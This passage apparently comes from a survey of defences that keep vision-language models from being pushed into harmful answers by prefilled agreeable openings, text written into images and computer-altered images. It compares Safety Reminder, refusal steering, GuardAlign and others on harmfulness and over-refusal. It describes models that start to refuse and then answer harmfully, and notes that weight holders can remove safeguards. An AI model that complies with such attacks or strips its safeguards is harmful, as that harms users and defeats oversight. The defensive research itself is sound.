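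To train the vectors, Tang and colleagues prefilled part of a harmful answer, added the vectors and rewarded the model for refusing. This closely resembles the first term of Qi and colleagues' objective, except that training changes only the inserted vectors. Tang and colleagues also inserted the vectors into good answers to harmless questions and rewarded the model for continuing normally.

The table shows results without and with the defence. The first column gives the average across three sets of harmful requests. The second gives results for images that an attacker has altered by computer to provoke harmful replies.

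| Model | Harmful requests answered | Answered with altered images | MM-Vet ability score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% → 3.2% | 94.2% → 3.6% | 31.4 → 31.0 | 0.5% → 1.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 18.2% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 5.4% | 10.5 → 10.5 | 11.9% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.9% → 0.7% | 95.4% → 7.9% | 59.0 → 55.8 | 1.4% → 4.6% |

The two weaker models lost almost no ability, while Qwen2-VL lost about three points, which Tang and colleagues attribute to new refusals of normal questions. Generation was about 10 per cent slower.

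The classifier raised more false alarms than one might expect from the refusal rates. Its published precision and recall imply that, in a test on LLaVA with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, it flagged about 55 of the harmless ones. The classifier checks a 256-token reply 16 times and flags it if any result is above the threshold. Because the researchers had also trained the vectors on good answers, the model could often continue normally after a false alarm. Without that part of the training, LLaVA answered almost no harmful requests, but its ability score fell to 28.7.

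The Safety Reminder is a plausible defence against forced openings because it is trained on prefilled harmful beginnings, and it can intervene well after the opening has ended. However, the main tests did not include a required phrase, and Tang and colleagues state that they did not test it against attacks that add optimised text to the prompt.

### Steering with refusal directions learned from text

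Removing the refusal direction makes a model stop refusing, so strengthening it might make the model refuse more reliably. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested this on five open-weight vision-language models. They computed each direction from text alone because harmful images are harder to collect.

Simply amplifying the direction caused many false refusals. In Gemma 3, the activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly towards refusal, as if having an image mattered more than what it showed. This could help to explain why a blank image makes some models more cautious, although D'Incà and colleagues did not test that. They estimated the part common to all images by averaging the activations $\mu$ for randomly coloured pictures, then subtracted it before measuring the refusal signal:

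$$\bar h = h + \alpha \max\!\left(0,\ \langle h - \mu,\ \hat r \rangle\right)\hat r$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets give how far the corrected activation points along $\hat r$. If the corrected activation points away from refusal, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, $\alpha$ makes the step as long as the distance to the average activation for refused text prompts or the average for accepted ones, whichever is nearer. The method applies this change at one layer, to the prompt and the first generated token.

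The next table shows results without and with steering. For the first two columns of figures, the models captioned pictures, and software counted refusals by their wording. For the third, the attack combined harmful images with harmful instructions, and a judge model scored the replies.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Unsafe replies under attack | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
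| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 62.6% → 17.9% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 59.0% → 2.4% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 37.4% → 20.2% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 8.0% → 0.4% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 8.8% → 0.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Molmo2 needed the correction for images, and refused 99.2 per cent of safe pictures without it. Qwen3.5 still captioned nearly every safe picture, but lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images. One test of over-refusal is therefore not enough.

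On InternVL3.5, steering produced refusal wording in 88.3 per cent of replies under attack, but the judge rated only 79.8 per cent of replies safe. At least 8.5 per cent of replies therefore contained a refusal phrase along with material that the judge rated unsafe.

D'Incà and colleagues steer only the first generated token because they expect it to determine most of what follows. Their main experiments do not include forced openings. Kwon's results give some reason to doubt that steering one token would work against prefilled openings, because a change at a single opening token restored far fewer refusals than a change spread over several.

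### Asking for a safe opening

If an agreeable opening can lead a model into a harmful answer, a cautious opening might prevent one. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to answer harmlessly and legally and suggests beginning with "As an AI assistant". Because the prompt only instructs the model to use this opening, the model can ignore it.

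With an opening of this kind, the model sometimes began to refuse, wrote a word such as "However" and then gave the harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's attention to the safety instruction declined in deeper layers. GuardAlign therefore strengthens attention from the words of the user's request to the safety instruction in the middle layers, where text and image information mix most.

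GuardAlign also masks suspicious parts of the image before the model processes it. It uses CLIP, a separate model that represents pictures and text in the same format, to compare each patch of the image with descriptions of unsafe content. It scores each patch by optimal transport, which measures how closely one set of items can be matched to another, and blacks out patches that match the unsafe descriptions too closely.

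On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues measured the contribution of the parts using harmful questions about images.

| Version | Harmful replies | Helpfulness score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.0% | 7.64 |
| Strengthened attention, no masking | 32.1% | 8.05 |
| Strengthened attention and masking | 10.3% | 8.63 |

Masking the image produced the larger part of the reduction. The table omits the safe opening without strengthened attention, so the opening's separate effect cannot be determined from it. It also omits masking alone, which might have achieved most of the final result.

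Zhu and colleagues also directly tested agreeable openings combined with images. They wrote requests inside pictures and sent them once with the usual typed text and once with an added instruction to begin the reply agreeably. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model rated harmful.

| Model | No defence | No defence, agreeable opening | GuardAlign | GuardAlign, agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
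| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.6% | 66.4% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 47.4% | 52.8% | 12.5% | 8.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 22.6% | 50.8% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 49.4% | 63.4% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 40.4% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 41.6% | 44.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Without a defence, the agreeable opening raised the rate by 28 points on InternLM-XComposer and 14 on LLaVA-NeXT. The other differences were below 6 points and could be due to chance, given roughly 500 requests per condition. Unlike the competition entries, this comparison changes only the instruction about the opening and leaves plenty of room for the rate to rise. Every version includes an image, so the comparison cannot show whether an image makes an opening more effective.

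With GuardAlign, the prompt contained two competing suggestions about how to begin the response. The agreeable one clearly raised the rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 3.4 to 15.3 per cent. On the other six models, the two rates differed by no more than four percentage points.

The scoring rule especially affects the results for this defence. Zhu and colleagues also published rates from keyword matching, and their list of refusal phrases includes "as an AI". Keyword matching would therefore count a harmful answer as a refusal if it began with the suggested safe opening. On LLaVA-1.5-13B with the agreeable opening, GuardAlign's rate was 3.0 per cent when scored by keyword matching and 16.3 per cent when scored by the judge.

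GuardAlign did not reduce LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions about images. On one standard test, accuracy rose from 78.5 to 79.2 per cent. GuardAlign increased the time needed to process the harmful questions from 37 to 42 minutes. The accuracy tests do not measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

We cannot rank GuardAlign and the Safety Reminder by their published rates, because the rates reported for the same undefended model differ. On FigStep, the set of requests written in pictures, Tang and colleagues report that undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful replies 79.7 per cent of the time, while Zhu and colleagues report 58.6 per cent. Both teams used the same judge model, so the 21-point gap must come from other details of the set-up.

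### Warnings, examples and neutral openings

A simpler defence adds a written warning to the prompt. AdaShield, which Tang and colleagues used for comparison, picks a suitable warning from a prepared collection. On MiniGPT-v2 it stopped every harmful answer in the three main tests but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.9 to 75.9 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 with AdaShield still answered half the harmful requests and refused 29 per cent of the harmless ones.

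Using worked examples in the prompt as a defence involves a similar trade-off. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses helped protect models against prefilled openings, but also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Even a polite, neutral opening can cause over-refusal if it appears only in safety training, as "Thank you for asking!" did in *Refuse without Refusal*. A developer who wants a standard opening might avoid this by also using it in ordinary helpful replies, so that the model does not learn to associate it with refusal.

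### Defences when the user runs the weights

A downloaded model includes any defence built into its parameters, but a defence in the surrounding software works only if the person running the model keeps it.

| Defence | Where it acts | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Parameters | Train the model again |
| Safety checks from pretraining | Parameters, with help from the chat template | Train again and change the template |
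| Decision before the reply | Parameters and system prompt | Change the prompt or write the decision |
| Safety Reminder | Learned vectors and generating software | Run the model without them |
| Refusal steering | Generating software | Leave it out, or remove the direction |
| GuardAlign | Prompt, image processing and generating software | Leave it out |

Recovery training and safety checks from pretraining are therefore the best candidates for resisting a local user who only prefills a reply. Neither works well if that user also trains the model. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model remained vulnerable to training on harmful examples, although it often resisted it better than the original model.

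Li and colleagues measured how much of their protection depended on the provider. In their main test, the provider mixed about 30 safety examples into a customer's training data and changed the chat template so that every reply opened with a safety check, which is itself a forced opening used for protection. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 20.8 per cent after harmless training and from 7.0 to 79.5 per cent after training on harmful examples.

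Software defences remain useful when a company runs an open-weight model for others, because users of a homework helper, for example, cannot switch off the Safety Reminder or alter the model's activations. The company can also refuse prefilled replies, as Anthropic does for its newer models, although users can still instruct the model to open with a particular phrase. Some hosted models still accept prefills, so an operator that uses an outside provider needs to check whether its chosen model does.
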